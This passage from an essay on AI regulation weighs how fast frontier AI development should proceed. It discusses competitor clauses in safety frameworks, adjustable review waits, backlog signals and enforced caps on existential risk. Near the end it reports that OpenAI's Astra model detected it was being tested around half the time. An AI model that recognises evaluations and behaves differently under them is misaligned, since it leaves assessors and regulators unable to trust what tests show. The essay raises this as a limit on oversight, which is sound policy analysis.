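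That justifies a faster pace only if the companies keep their promises. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Independent evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei has proposed, could at least show whether the companies are complying. Until there is some evidence that they are, the longer, binding lag is the safer basis for a rule.

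Revising the pace as evidence comes in requires the least foresight, because nobody has to know the elasticity in advance. Under Amodei's November proposal, regulators could extend the 60-to-90-day wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). They could lengthen it when reviewers fell behind or made errors at a higher rate, and shorten it again once reviewers caught up.

But the warning may come late, because a queue hardly grows until the load is close to capacity. If the figures take three months to collect and the decision takes another three, a pace that doubles every year will have risen by 41 per cent before anything changes. So the starting pace has to leave some spare capacity. The figures also have to come from someone other than the overloaded institution. For example, the official error rate for unemployment benefits fell in 2020 because states had stopped checking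 for part of the year.

Backlogs also leave out work that nobody has started. In 1880, machines were killing thousands of workers a year, but there was no backlog of unfinished compensation laws. A revised pace would have to depend on unaddressed harms as well as backlogs, and officials would have to agree in advance on which harms count. Otherwise they would argue again at every review about whether to slow down.

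None of this works for a disaster that can't be allowed to happen even once. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate it, and the government would enforce a maximum. It gives the example of keeping existential risk below 1 per cent a month, which would still allow about 11 per cent over a year. It acknowledges that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. The assessors would also need tests they can trust. 80,000 Hours notes that when researchers tested OpenAI's Astra model, it detected the test around half the time.
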